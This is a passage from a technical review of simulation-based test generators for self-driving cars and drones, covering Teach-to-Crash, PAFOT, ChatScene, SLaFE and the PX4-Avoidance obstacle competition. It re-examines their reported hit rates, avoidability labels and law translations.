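| 50–60 s | 30 mph, front left (1) | 20 mph, ahead (2) |

The first car cuts in from the left and slows down, while the second blocks the lane on the right. If the tested car survives this, the second car cuts in and brakes. (Ghazal and colleagues describe cells 5 and 4 as "right" and "front-right", but these labels don't fit a grid numbered clockwise from the front left.)

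The cell is only a target, and a car's speed may prevent it from getting there. If the tested car is doing 60 mph and another car is doing 32 mph, the tested car gains 12.5 metres every second, so the slower car will soon be behind it whatever cell the scenario specifies.

The grid comes from *PAFOT* (Crespo-Rodriguez, Neelofar and Aleti, 2024), where it was designed to avoid wasting simulations on cars too far away to matter. In PAFOT, each cell is as long as the tested car and as wide as its lane, and an adversarial car aims for the centre of its cell. The target in cell 2 is therefore one car length ahead of the tested car's centre, so if both cars are equally long, their bumpers touch. Ghazal and colleagues describe their grid as the same but give no dimensions. Their adversarial cars are small Nissan Micras. If the tested car were 4.7 metres long and the Micra 3.7 metres, the gap would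 be half a metre. A scenario that puts a car in cell 2 would then require the two cars to nearly collide, which makes a high collision rate less surprising.

PAFOT also checks that each move leads to a neighbouring cell, and replaces any move that doesn't. Without this check, an instruction could send a car from the left side to the right, straight through the tested car. The validator in Teach-to-Crash doesn't include this check.

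### One round of the search

The Student is GPT-5-nano. Its prompt contains the results of the last ten scenarios and asks for ten new ones in JSON. The new scenarios should differ from one another and cause frequent, early collisions that are preferably avoidable.

The validator then checks that each scenario has two cars with six pairs each and discards those that don't. It moves out-of-range speeds and cells to the nearest permitted value. The prompt also has a rule against the Student sending both cars to the same cell at once, but the validator doesn't enforce it. CARLA runs the remaining scenarios, and the results go into a history that includes whether there was a collision, when it happened and whether the tested car could have avoided it.

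Each search has 45 rounds and at most 450 scenarios. Ghazal and colleagues ran ten searches in each setup, for a maximum of 4,500 scenarios per setup. Of these, 4,493 ran in Setup A and 4,498 in Setup B, so the small model almost never broke the format.

RVSG revised one scenario at a time, whereas here the feedback covers a whole batch. The Teacher, GPT-5-mini, joins in only when a rule detects stagnation. After each round, the program calculates the collision rate and the average time to collision over the last ten scenarios. It compares them with reference values saved when the search last made progress:

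- The collision rate passes if it is at least 90%, or at least 2 percentage points above the reference.
- The time passes if it is at most 12 seconds, or at least 1 second below the reference.

If both pass, the current values become the new reference and the Student continues without advice. If either fails, the Teacher receives the last ten results and writes one line of guidance for the next round. For example, the guidance might be to move one car in front of the tested car while the other blocks the way out to the side.

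Suppose the reference is a collision rate of 80% and a time of 20 seconds. The next ten scenarios reach 90% and 19.5 seconds. The time has improved by only half a second, so the program calls the Teacher. If the following round reaches 90% and 18.8 seconds, both conditions are met and 18.8 seconds becomes the new reference time. The time must then fall to 17.8 seconds to pass again.

This rule is hard to keep satisfying. Collisions came after 17 to 19 seconds on average, well after the 12-second target, so most rounds could pass only by beating the reference by another full second. Ghazal and colleagues describe the Teacher's interventions as infrequent, but 78% of the scenarios in Setup A (about 35 of 45 rounds) and 90% in Setup B (about 40 of 45) followed its guidance.

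### Two rivals that also seek danger

PAFOT searches the same grid with a genetic algorithm. Its objective function combines the shortest estimated time to collision, the smallest distance between the cars, a safety distance based on their speeds and accelerations, and how soon a collision occurs. PAFOT searches more intensively around promising scenarios, and it too responds when scores stop improving, by restarting from random scenarios.

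The other rival method, *ChatScene* (Zhang, Xu and Li, 2024), starts from text. A language model describes a dangerous situation, such as a car ahead braking suddenly, then splits the description into the other vehicle's behaviour, the shape of the road and the starting positions. *ChatScene* looks up matching code for each part in a prepared library and assembles it into a script. The script gives ranges for values such as speed, and each simulation draws from them.

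Ghazal and colleagues use ChatScene as an open-loop baseline. ChatScene's language model gets no simulation results back, but the original system does use them to adjust the ranges from which it draws parameter values. After every ten simulations, it takes the values that led to collisions and limits further draws to within one standard deviation of their mean. If the other car's speed in those collisions averaged 6 with a standard deviation of 1.5, the next draws would lie between 4.5 and 7.5. Ghazal and colleagues adapted ChatScene to their set-up and don't mention whether they kept this step.

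Both rival methods search for collisions, so neither is an untargeted baseline. The closest substitute is in PAFOT's own evaluation, which used the same map, the Traffic Manager and two adversarial cars. Random changes to the other cars' driving caused a collision in 997 of 4,000 scenarios (25%), while PAFOT caused one in 3,981 of 4,945 (81%). Targeting collisions clearly helped there, although a driver that crashes in a quarter of random tests is not very hard to make crash. A test that drew cells and speeds at random from the grid would also be useful, because it would show how many collisions result from the grid alone.

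### Hit rate and discovery rate

The hit rate is the failure rate for collisions, and the discovery rate is the number of collisions per hour of simulated time. The two measures can rank generators differently, because a run with an early collision takes only a few seconds while one without a collision takes a full minute.

| | Teach-to-Crash | PAFOT | ChatScene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate, Setup A | 91.10% | 77.67% | 52.40% |
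| Hit rate, Setup B | 90.48% | 80.50% | 75.65% |
| Hit rate, average | 90.79% | 79.09% | 64.03% |
| Time to collision, average | 18.3 s | 23.7 s | 30.3 s |
| Collisions per simulated hour, Setup A | 127.7 | 161.8 | 42.5 |

Teach-to-Crash had the best hit rate and the earliest collisions. In Setup A, each of its ten searches beat every PAFOT and ChatScene search on both measures. The hit rate counts every scenario that ran, not just the worst of several attempts. The budgets were similar, at roughly 450 scenarios per search for Teach-to-Crash, 470 for PAFOT and 380 for ChatScene.

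PAFOT had a higher reported discovery rate than Teach-to-Crash, averaging 179 collisions per hour over both setups against 136. Its results varied much more in Setup A, with a standard deviation of 69 between searches compared with 15. The difference in discovery rate was statistically significant in Setup B but not in Setup A (p = 0.063). Ghazal and colleagues suggest that a few PAFOT searches found a part of the grid where cars collide almost immediately.

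The reported figures don't support that explanation well. In Setup A, 77.67% of PAFOT's scenarios ended in a collision, after 22.4 seconds on average. If the others lasted the full minute, the average run took

0.7767 × 22.4 + 0.2233 × 60 ≈ 30.8 seconds

which gives about 91 collisions per hour instead of 162. The same calculation gives 42 for ChatScene, as reported, and 155 for Teach-to-Crash, which is more than the reported 128. A burst of almost immediate collisions should also have lowered PAFOT's average time in the affected searches, but that average varied little. In their own evaluation, Crespo-Rodriguez and colleagues found 3,981 collisions in 38.7 hours of simulation, or 103 per hour. PAFOT's lead is therefore doubtful unless many of its runs ended early without a collision.

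Neither measure includes the language models' response time. Ghazal and colleagues don't report total running time or model costs, and they don't claim that their method is faster or cheaper overall.

### How different the collisions are

To measure diversity, Ghazal and colleagues reduce each scenario to twelve entries, one for each car in each ten-second segment. Each entry records the car's target cell and its target speed, grouped in steps of 10 mph. The distance between two scenarios is one minus the fraction of their distinct entries that they share. Two scenarios that differ in one entry share 11 of 13 distinct entries, so the distance between them is 2/13, or about 0.15.

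The average distance over both setups was 0.547 for Teach-to-Crash, 0.522 for ChatScene and about 0.34 for PAFOT. Two Teach-to-Crash scenarios typically shared seven or eight of their twelve entries, while two PAFOT scenarios shared nine or ten. Teach-to-Crash's average was substantially higher than PAFOT's but only slightly higher than ChatScene's, and in Setup A the difference from ChatScene was smaller than the variation between Teach-to-Crash's own searches.

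Ghazal and colleagues also count "failure clusters", which are distinct sets of twelve entries that led to a collision. In Setup A, Teach-to-Crash found 405 clusters per search, against 236 for PAFOT and 199 for ChatScene. Its higher count reflects more collisions. Teach-to-Crash had 409 per search and ChatScene about 201, and nearly all of them were distinct for both methods. Only PAFOT often repeated a set.

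Most of the entries may also describe driving that never took place, because a collision after about 18 seconds ends the run during the second of its six segments. Two scenarios with the same first 20 seconds can end in the same collision and still count as separate failures because their unused instructions differ. Comparing the recorded paths up to impact would avoid this. Ghazal and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't check whether the three methods found the same failures, and that they didn't compare them with a method designed to maximise diversity.

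### What the Teacher contributed

Ghazal and colleagues divided the scenarios from their runs into those the Student wrote alone and those it wrote with guidance:

| | Scenarios | Collisions | Mean hit rate | Reported collisions per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setup A, Student alone | 1,000 | 929 | 92.58% | 29.37 |
| Setup A, with guidance | 3,493 | 3,164 | 90.78% | 98.31 |
| Setup B, Student alone | 470 | 432 | 91.83% | 15.44 |
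| Setup B, with guidance | 4,028 | 3,638 | 90.34% | 129.30 |

Teach-to-Crash emphasises that guided scenarios account for more than 77% of all collisions. In Setup A, however, guided scenarios also make up 78% of all scenarios, so they would account for about the same share of collisions if guidance had no effect. The hourly collision rates have the same problem. In each setup, the guided and unguided rates add up exactly to the rate for the whole system, so both were calculated using the total simulated time instead of the time each group used. The guided group has a higher rate because it is larger. Per scenario, the Student produced collisions slightly more often without guidance.

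This doesn't show that the Teacher made things worse. The program calls the Teacher when results have stalled, so its guidance comes at harder points in the search, while the Student usually works alone after a good round. The Student can also copy ideas from earlier guided scenarios, because its prompt includes their results. Measuring the Teacher's effect would require complete searches without it. Ghazal and colleagues note that they also didn't test the same model in both roles or one stronger model doing both jobs. The high hit rate of the unguided scenarios suggests that a small model with recent results and a tight grid may be enough.

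### Avoidable and unavoidable collisions

An adversarial car can always cause a collision by driving into the tested car. *AuthSim* (2025) gives the example of one that hits a normally driving car from behind or from the side, and argues that such collisions are of no practical use for testing. Ghazal and colleagues therefore label each collision as avoidable or unavoidable. They look at the two seconds before impact and call the collision avoidable if, at any sampled moment, the tested car had at least 5 metres of free space to the side or enough clear road ahead to stop. The stopping distance is

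d = v²/(2 × 6.5) + 1.5 metres

where v is the car's speed in metres per second, 6.5 is the assumed braking in metres per second squared and 1.5 metres is a safety margin. At 60 mph, or 26.8 metres per second, the car needs 56.8 metres. At 48 mph, or 21.5 metres per second, it needs 36.9.

Speed alone can change whether a collision is labelled avoidable. Suppose the tested car drives at a steady speed into a stationary vehicle and has no room to move aside. At 60 mph it covers 53.6 metres in the two-second window, so the obstacle was never far enough away for the car to stop, and the collision counts as unavoidable. At 48 mph it covers 42.9 metres, more than the 36.9 it needs, so the same mistake counts as avoidable. The label changes at about 56 mph. A tester who assumed braking of 7 metres per second squared instead of 6.5 would label both collisions avoidable.

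| Share of collisions labelled avoidable | Setup A (60 mph) | Setup B (48 mph) |
|---|---|---|
| Teach-to-Crash | 39.8% | 80.3% |
| PAFOT | 30.9% | 30.8% |
| ChatScene | 23.6% | 78.7% |

Teach-to-Crash has the highest share in both setups, but its lead over PAFOT in Setup A is half the standard deviation between its own searches, and its lead over ChatScene in Setup B is less than two points. It also had an advantage because the Student was instructed to find avoidable collisions and told which earlier ones had been avoidable. The jump from Setup A to Setup B for two of the three methods may be largely due to how speed affects the formula.

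The test makes errors in both directions. If the tested car is doing 60 mph and runs into a car doing 32 mph, the gap two seconds earlier was 25 metres. The formula requires 57 because it assumes the tested car has to stop completely. In fact it only has to lose 28 mph, and at the assumed rate of braking this would use up about 12 metres of the gap. The collision was avoidable, but without free space to the side it gets the opposite label. Now suppose an adversarial car hits the tested car from behind on an empty road. There is plenty of clear road ahead, so the collision counts as avoidable, although braking would have made it worse. (Ghazal and colleagues mention that the software can exclude collisions from behind, but not whether it did so here.)

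Teach-to-Crash acknowledges the test's weakness. The researchers chose its limits themselves, without an external standard, and they regard an "avoidable" label as weak evidence of a correctable fault.

### When a collision reveals a fault

Who caused a collision is a separate question from whether the tested car could have prevented it. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) determines the cause with rules adapted from nuPlan, a driving benchmark. The tested car is at fault if it drives into a vehicle ahead or a stationary one. It is not at fault if it is standing still, or if another vehicle hits it from behind while it stays in its lane.

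These rules would blame the tested car for some collisions that no driver could prevent. If an adversarial car doing 32 mph cuts in half a metre ahead of a tested car doing 48 mph, they touch 0.07 seconds later, which is too soon for any driver to react. The rules would still blame the tested car because it drove into a vehicle ahead of it.

*Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) explains that UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, forbids collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". To decide which collisions are preventable, the regulation proposes simulating a skilled and attentive human driver in the same situation. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) points out that this standard allows some risk to remain.

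A test generator could apply the same idea by replaying each collision with a different response from the tested car. In *ReactBench-AD* (2026), a program replays the tested car's recorded path with constant braking at any rate up to 8 metres per second squared. If none of these rates prevents an at-fault collision with the inserted obstacle within four seconds, the collision counts as unavoidable. This check would correct both errors above, since it accounts for the other vehicle's movement and doesn't assume that a clear road ahead protects the car from being hit from behind, but it leaves out steering. *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis* (2020) describes an earlier avoidability check that lets testers give unavoidable collisions a lower priority.

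Teach-to-Crash would benefit more from such a check than from a few extra points on the hit rate. Its objectives partly conflict, because collisions should be early and frequent but also avoidable. Blocking the tested car's way out, as the guidance instructs, removes the space the car needs to avoid a collision. The software also estimates which car was at fault, but Ghazal and colleagues report no results from this estimate.

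### A learned driver

Ghazal and colleagues also tested a version of TransFuser in Setup A. *TransFuser* (2022) describes the system as a neural network that combines camera images with laser measurements and learns to drive by imitation. It crashed less often than the Traffic Manager, with a hit rate of about 74% (inferred from the reported figures) compared with 91%. But it apparently had more opportunity to prevent its crashes, since Ghazal and colleagues labelled 84% of them avoidable, compared with 40% for the Traffic Manager.

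They take this as evidence that Teach-to-Crash can find avoidable failures in a second kind of driver. But the "avoidable" label depends heavily on speed, and they don't report how fast TransFuser drove. They also didn't run PAFOT, ChatScene or ordinary traffic against it, so some of the collisions might have happened without an adversary.

TransFuser has improved since the version Ghazal and colleagues cite. According to *History of the TransFuser Family*, the 2022 paper describes version 3, and by December 2025 version 6 was the best model on all benchmarks of the CARLA leaderboard 2.0. *LEAD* (2025) reports that version 6 more than doubled the previous best results on two of CARLA's benchmarks. Ghazal and colleagues have not yet tried Apollo or Autoware, which are more complete driving systems. Their scenarios involve only two other cars following lanes on one map, with no turns or junctions.

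## SLaFE: traffic laws turned into search constraints

Unlike Teach-to-Crash, where a language model wrote every scenario, SLaFE uses one only before the search starts, to translate a traffic law into conditions that a program can check. An evolutionary algorithm then looks for scenarios in which the tested car breaks that law. Liu, Li and colleagues tried SLaFE with ten Chinese and American laws on Apollo 7.0, a version of Baidu's open-source driving software (*LLM-Based Semantic Modeling and Cooperative Evolutionary Fuzzing for Traffic Violation Scenario Generation*, 2026).

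### Laws encoded by hand

Earlier tools of this kind needed a person to encode each law. Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2022) wrote Chinese traffic laws as temporal-logic formulas for *LawBreaker* and used a genetic algorithm, guided by robustness, to search for violations. They tested 24 laws, and Apollo broke 14. To encode the laws, they had to settle points that the law leaves open. For example, Article 38 lets a car that has passed the stop line continue on yellow, but doesn't specify how promptly. Sun and colleagues required the car to be moving within two time steps, and let users change that number.

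*VioHawk* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2024) replaced the formulas with areas on the map. For example, when the light is red, the strip of road just beyond the stop line becomes forbidden, and the car breaks the law if any part of it enters that strip. Someone still had to choose the areas and conditions for each law, and Li and colleagues suggested that a language model could do this. SLaFE keeps the forbidden areas and uses a language model to choose the areas and conditions.

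### One law, from text to verdict

One of the ten laws forbids driving over a crosswalk while a pedestrian is on it. SLaFE gives the law's text to GPT-4o-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in 2024. The model first describes the moment of the violation in JSON, listing the car, the pedestrian and the crosswalk, their movements and positions, and what the car does wrong.

In a second stage, the model answers five separate questions about this description. For the crosswalk law, the answers would be roughly these:

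| Field | Answer |
|---|---|
| The car's intention | drive across the crosswalk |
| Place of the violation | crosswalk |
| Required state of road users | a pedestrian is walking |
| Position relative to the place | on it |
| Required map elements | a crosswalk |

A program combines the answers into a condition (a pedestrian is walking on the crosswalk), a forbidden region (the crosswalk) and an action (the car drives into it). It then builds a starting scene on a map of San Francisco, in which a pedestrian is crossing at a crosswalk on the car's route. For parking laws, it keeps the traffic lights green, presumably so that a car waiting at a red light doesn't count as parked.

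The search varies the positions and speeds of the other road users. SLaFE's changes build on VioHawk's, which alter a vehicle's speed by 1 to 5 metres per second or move its starting point by 0.5 to 10 metres. The fitness function is

score = (reachable area inside the forbidden region) / (total reachable area)

The reachable area is all the road the car could soon reach, given its speed and the obstacles around it. If this area covers 200 square metres and 30 of them lie on the crosswalk, the score is 30/200, or 0.15. If the program then adds a vehicle at the front right that takes away 80 square metres of legal road, the score rises to 30/120, or 0.25. To find such changes, SLaFE lays a three-by-three grid around the car and shrinks the legal space in the cell that has the most. If other vehicles block the way to the crosswalk, it adjusts their behaviour to open a path.

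Apollo then drives the new scene in the LGSVL simulator. If the car enters the crosswalk while the pedestrian is on it, SLaFE records a violation. It also adds the scene to the law's population, the set of scenes from which it breeds new ones. Once the population is full, a new scene is added only if it scores higher than an old one.

This score gives the search a graded value to increase even when a law can only be obeyed or broken, which was the problem Giamattei and colleagues had with traffic rules. But it measures what the car could do, so a car that brakes calmly for the pedestrian may score as high as one that nearly drives on. A score of 1 would mean that the car has no legal place left to go. Li and colleagues say their changes aim to leave it "no choice but to drive into the hazardous ones". A violation the car could not avoid is as uninformative as an unavoidable collision, and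 Liu and colleagues report no check for such violations.

Some evidence suggests that such searches find real faults. Li and colleagues traced violations to Apollo's code and found, for instance, that its lane-change check covered single solid lines but not double yellow ones. Apollo's developers have since patched this.

### What makes the evolution cooperative

VioHawk searches for violations of one law at a time, while SLaFE searches for violations of all ten together. SLaFE groups laws whose starting scenes have similar settings and keeps a separate population of scenes for each law. After running a scene, it scores the scene for the law it was meant to break and for the other laws in the group. If the scene looks promising for another law, SLaFE adds it to that law's population too, along with the changes that produced it.

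The laws on red and yellow lights show why this can help. Both forbid the same strip of road beyond the stop line and differ only in the colour of the light. A scene in which the car reaches the line just too late to break the yellow-light law may be a good starting point for finding a violation of the red-light law. Scoring the scene against both laws takes some computation but no extra simulation.

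Liu and colleagues tested the effect of sharing by switching it off. With sharing, SLaFE found violations of all ten laws, averaging 5.5 simulations and 5.1 minutes per law. Without it, SLaFE found violations of nine and averaged 11.7 simulations and 8.6 minutes. The law it missed forbids driving over a crosswalk when another vehicle has stopped behind the crosswalk. When SLaFE searched for violations of this law alone, it never produced the necessary interaction between the vehicles. With sharing, it could reuse scenes from the traffic-light laws, in which vehicles stop anyway. Sharing made almost no difference for the law on overtaking, which took 20.5 minutes with sharing and 20.9 without.

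### Ten laws that Apollo was known to break

Liu and colleagues compared SLaFE with six other tools and allowed three hours of computing time. VioHawk found violations of nine laws. ABLE, which *Testing Automated Driving Systems by Breaking Many Laws Efficiently* (2023) presents as an improvement on earlier searches for violations, found violations of three. LawBreaker found violations of two laws and AutoFuzz of one, while AV-Fuzzer and DriveFuzz found none. The table gives the reported minutes to the first violation for the two best tools.

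| Law | VioHawk | SLaFE |
|---|---|---|
| No crossing on red | 10.2 | 3.4 |
| No crossing on yellow from behind the stop line | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| No hindering adjacent traffic when overtaking | 21.0 | 20.5 |
| No driving over a crosswalk where a vehicle has stopped | not found | 2.2 |
| No driving over a crosswalk with a pedestrian on it | 5.4 | 3.5 |
| No parking on a crosswalk | 9.4 | 1.8 |
| No parking within 20 feet of a crosswalk | 6.8 | 7.7 |
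| No parking within 30 feet of a traffic light | 14.1 | 1.3 |
| No parking within 30 feet of a stop sign | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| No turning into an intersection with a pedestrian on the crosswalk | 7.4 | 4.4 |

The two columns measure time differently. VioHawk's times run from the start of the search for each law. SLaFE searches for violations of all the laws at once, so Liu and colleagues count only the time since it last found a violation of a different law. If SLaFE found a violation of one law after 20 minutes and of the next after 21.3, the second would be listed at 1.3 minutes, even though the population had been evolving from the start. The individual times therefore can't show that sharing made a particular law easy to break. The totals are a fairer comparison. SLaFE needed about 51 minutes for all ten laws, and VioHawk needed 81 for its nine.

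Without sharing, SLaFE was hardly better than VioHawk. Both found violations of nine laws, in an average of 8.6 minutes for SLaFE and 9.0 for VioHawk, and both missed the same law. The gain in speed seems to come from the cooperative search, while the language model mainly saves people the work of encoding the laws.

SLaFE's lead over VioHawk, ten laws to nine, is also uncertain. In Li and colleagues' own experiments, VioHawk found violations of the law it missed here at five different junctions, taking 6 to 12 minutes each time. The different result might be due to different starting scenes, or to bad luck, since Liu and colleagues report no repeated searches. VioHawk's search time for a single law can vary widely between junctions. For example, it took between 4 and 20 minutes to make Apollo park on a crosswalk.

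All ten laws come from VioHawk's benchmark. Li and colleagues chose them because Apollo 7.0 was already known to break them, so SLaFE rediscovered known violations. VioHawk was also tested on a harder set of ten laws with no published violations, and Apollo 7.0 broke nine of them. Liu and colleagues call SLaFE's scenarios diverse but don't measure their diversity, so it's unclear whether a longer search would find new faults or repeat the same one.

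The benchmark shows that targeting traffic laws matters. Li and colleagues ran AV-Fuzzer, which searches for collisions and near misses, on 42 tasks and checked its scenarios for the same traffic violations. None of its nearly 11,000 scenarios contained a violation they were looking for. Neither project tried random changes to the same starting scenes, which would show how much those scenes contribute to the results.

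### A precise search for the wrong violation

A mistranslated law spoils every later run, so Liu and colleagues checked both stages of the translation. Ten people with computer science backgrounds rated the descriptions of the violations on a five-point scale. Their ratings were mostly favorable, but lower for the states of the road users. When a law didn't specify these states, the model inferred them from context and sometimes added irrelevant objects or incorrect states.

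For the second stage, two researchers worked out the correct answers to the five questions and compared the model's answers with them. They also tried simpler ways of prompting:

| Method | Laws translated correctly |
|---|---|
| One prompt, straight from the legal text | 7 of 10 |
| One prompt that first asks for the description | 1 of 10 |
| Two stages, with a single prompt for all five answers | 3 of 10 |
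| Two stages, with a separate prompt for each answer | 10 of 10 |

Liu and colleagues take this as support for describing the violation first, but both methods that added only the description did worse than the single direct prompt. Results improved when the separate questions were added, and nobody tested those questions on the legal text alone. Ten correct translations are also weak evidence of reliability, because a method that mistranslates a quarter of all laws would still get ten in a row right about 6% of the time.

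Larger tests have found errors. In *TARGET*, Deng, Yao and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 translate 98 rules from the Texas driver handbook. It got 71 completely right with one prompt, 73 when asked to check its answer, and 90 when it also had to match its wording to a fixed vocabulary. In some of the remaining errors, the model confused what the car was doing with what it ought to do. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that when a provision mentioned only traffic lights, language models often linked it to intersections or crosswalks that the text didn't specify.

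People also make such mistakes. In their worked example of the crosswalk law, Liu and colleagues first require the pedestrian to be on the crosswalk, then leave this requirement out of the combined formula. Under the formula as written, a car would break the law by driving over an empty crosswalk while someone walks along the pavement. A search using this formula would find such false violations almost immediately and appear to have succeeded.

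Shortening a law before giving it to the model can also introduce an error. The first law in the table says that vehicles cannot cross an intersection on red, but the full text of Article 38, which Sun and colleagues quote, allows a right turn on red if it doesn't hinder other vehicles or pedestrians. If Apollo's route turned right, a legal manoeuvre could count as a violation, and comparing the translation with the shortened sentence wouldn't reveal the problem. The yellow-light law, as written, is sometimes impossible to obey. A car doing 50 km/h needs about 15 metres to stop even under hard braking, and the light may change when the car is only three metres from the line.

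A better check is to test the translated law on recorded drives with known verdicts. Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Facilitating Logical Flaw Detection for Autonomous Driving Systems Through LLM-Empowered Oracle Generation*, had language models write 55 violation checkers for laws from four countries and regions, and measured 95.5% accuracy in detecting violations. Even that accuracy may be too low for a long search. Suppose 10 of 1,000 runs contain a real violation, and the checker is wrong in 4.5% of runs with a violation and 4.5% of runs without one. It would find nine or ten real violations and raise about 45 false alarms.

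In *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a type checker to screen the language model's output before the search. The model drafts a formula in which every clause names the vehicle it may change and the vehicles it may take into account. The checker rejects drafts that break these rules and returns the errors for repair, and a numerical optimiser then runs the search. When scenarios were judged independently of the formulas, the method produced at least one valid scenario for 11 of 16 types of pre-crash situation. The checker can catch a clause that moves the wrong vehicle, but not a wrong number, such as a limit of 20 feet that should have been 30.

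### Compared with writing each scenario

Once SLaFE has translated a law, it can generate new scenarios without calling the model, whereas LLM-Falsifier needed one call for every simulation. The search itself adds little computing time, with VioHawk's calculation of the reachable area taking 1.6 seconds for each moment it examines. In this experiment, though, SLaFE saved few or no calls. Judging by its prompts, it makes six calls per law, and it needed only 5.5 simulations on average to produce a violation. The advantage would grow in longer searches, or if engineers reused the translations on new maps and software versions.

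The numerical search can also make adjustments that are hard to express in words, such as starting a vehicle half a metre further back. LLM-Falsifier struggled with some requirements that needed this kind of tuning. SLaFE's search adjusts a promising scene in small steps, and the score shows whether each step brought the car closer to breaking a traffic law.

SLaFE loses the model's common sense about the scene. In RVSG, the model could give a worker a reason to walk into the aisle and revise the plan based on what the robot did. SLaFE's model never receives simulation results, so it can't detect that a scene is absurd or that its own translation has misdirected the search. The search adds a vehicle wherever the car has the most legal room, whether or not a driver would have a reason to be there. It also can't produce a child running after a ball unless someone has included that behaviour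 among the permitted changes.

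## Obstacle courses for drones: the PX4 competition and AutoSimTest

In most of the experiments so far, the researchers who built a test generator also chose what to compare it with and on what terms. Drone testing has a yearly competition that sets these terms in advance. *SBFT Tool Competition 2024* (Khatiri, Saurabh and colleagues, 2024) introduced the UAV (unmanned aerial vehicle) Testing Competition at SBFT, a workshop on automated software testing. ICST, a software testing conference, has co-hosted it since 2025. The 2026 ICST call is for generators that place obstacles so that a drone crashes or strays far from its path.

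The system under test is PX4-Avoidance, open-source software that uses a stereo camera to steer a drone around obstacles. It works with PX4, an open-source autopilot. The simulations run in Gazebo, the simulator that RVSG also used.

### Placing and scoring the boxes

A scenario consists of a fixed mission, which is a list of waypoints, and up to three box-shaped obstacles. The generator chooses the position, size and rotation of each box. The boxes must stand on the ground inside a 70-by-40-metre area without overlapping, be taller than the drone's flight height, and leave the drone a route to complete the mission. In 2025 and 2026, each generator could run 100 full simulations per mission while it searched.

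The drone violates the requirement if it comes within 1.5 metres of a box at any time. This is the kind of exact limit that PAL's requirements lacked, but a violation may be only a near miss. The organisers simulate up to 20 scenarios per mission, three times each, and award points for each run's closest approach: 5 points below 0.25 metres, 2 points from there to 1 metre, 1 point from there to 1.5 metres, and none beyond that. The score for a scenario is

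score = 10 × (average points) / (number of boxes² × average flight time in minutes)

Suppose a scenario has two boxes, the flights take four minutes, and the closest approaches are 0.2, 0.8 and 1.2 metres. The runs earn 5, 2 and 1 points, an average of 2.67, so the scenario scores 26.7/(4 × 4), or 1.67. With a third box and the same flights, it would score 0.74. The formula favours scenarios with few boxes and short flights. A mission's failure score is the sum of its scenarios' scores.

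In 2025, the diversity score started at 1 and fell as the boxes in different scenarios covered more of the same ground. The organisers ranked the generators on failures and diversity for each mission. They then added up the ranks, with failures weighted three times as heavily as diversity, so a lower total was better.

### The 2025 winner: random boxes and a rough simulator

The overall winner in 2025 was the generator described in *Pseudo-Random UAV Test Generation Using Low-Fidelity Path Simulator* (Shrinah and Eder, 2025). It places two boxes at random within a hand-designed pattern and uses neither a language model nor an evolutionary algorithm.

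The first box lies across the drone's path, with a third of its length on one side and two thirds on the other. The route planner prioritises directions close to the goal, so the drone goes round the shorter side. The second box stands close to the first and at right angles to it, so the drone has to fly an S-shaped curve between the two when it turns back towards the goal. The second box is 1.75 times as long as the first, which keeps the drone from going round it. The generator chooses the first box's length, angle and position at random and calculates the remaining values from them.

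Before it spends a full simulation on a scenario, the generator estimates the flight in a much simpler simulator. This low-fidelity simulator keeps the real route planner but replaces almost everything else:

1. It renders the boxes as a depth image from the drone's position and converts the image into the points that a stereo camera would measure.
2. The planner uses these points to choose the next part of the route.
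3. The simulator moves the drone in a straight line for an assumed tenth of a second, at up to 3 metres per second and more slowly if it has to turn sharply.

It doesn't model the flight controller or the physics of flight, and it doesn't wait for the planner's normal 100-millisecond cycle, since planning took only about 8 milliseconds on the computer used. If the estimated path comes within 1.5 metres of a box, the full simulator runs the scenario. If that flight also comes within 1.5 metres, the scenario goes into the final set.

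Shrinah and Eder say the simple simulator is about ten times faster than the full one. Shrinah and Bennett (2025), in *Model-Based UAV Test Case Generation*, estimate that 1,000 evaluations take about 100 hours in the full simulator and 1.5 hours in the simple one, which makes the simple one about 67 times faster.

### What the winner beat

Khatiri, Zohdinasab and colleagues (2025) report that the 2025 competition received five submissions. Lechthaler, Prandi and colleagues (2025) used evolutionary algorithms in *Evolv-1 at the ICST 2025 Tool Competition*. *TGen-UQ at the ICST 2025 Tool Competition* (2025) describes a form of reinforcement learning. *OptObstacles at the SBFT 2025 Tool* (2025) describes a numerical search over the boxes' sizes, positions and angles. None of the three used a language model. The fifth entrant was PALM, whose method Shrinah and Bennett don't describe. The organisers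 also ran Surrealist, the evolutionary generator, as a baseline. The table adds up the results from the three missions.

| Generator | Violations / scenarios evaluated | Failure score | Diversity score | Final rank value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-random (winner) | 24 / 57 | 17.26 | 2.57 | 6.50 |
| Evolv-1 | 20 / 60 | 13.04 | 2.57 | 7.75 |
| TGen-UQ | 2 / 17 | 1.95 | 2.84 | 10.75 |
| PALM | 40 / 60 | 4.52 | 1.47 | 12.00 |
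| Surrealist | 15 / 38 | 6.21 | 0.60 | 12.00 |
| OptObstacles | 1 / 12 | 0.44 | 2.75 | 13.25 |

The winner's lead over Evolv-1 was modest. More than half of the winner's failure score came from one mission, and Evolv-1 had the higher failure score on the other two. The ranking also depends heavily on the scoring formula. PALM caused by far the most violations, but its scenarios used up to three boxes and resembled one another. OptObstacles ranked first for diversity on one mission with only two scenarios, neither of which caused a violation.

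The result still matters for language-model generators, because much of what they are supposed to contribute is background knowledge. Two researchers wrote down a single idea about how the drone's planner behaves, let a random sampler fill in the numbers, and beat evolutionary search and reinforcement learning. However, they had to study the planner closely to come up with the idea, and the simple simulator needs access to the planner's code.

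Every scenario the winner submitted had already caused a violation in a full simulation. When the organisers simulated 57 of them three times each, the average closest approach was under 1.5 metres in only 24. Flights that ran out of time may explain some of the difference, but much of it probably comes from variation between runs or between computers. If a generator stops at the first violation in its own simulations, its count of failing scenarios can therefore be much too high.

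### One neural network for many missions

Even the simple simulator needs about five seconds per scenario. Shrinah, Bennett and Eder (2026), in *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs*, replaced it with a small neural network that takes far less time. Shrinah and Bennett had earlier timed a similar network at 65 seconds for 1,000 evaluations. The new network receives five numbers for each of two boxes (width, height, rotation and the two coordinates of its centre) and predicts how close the drone will come to either box.

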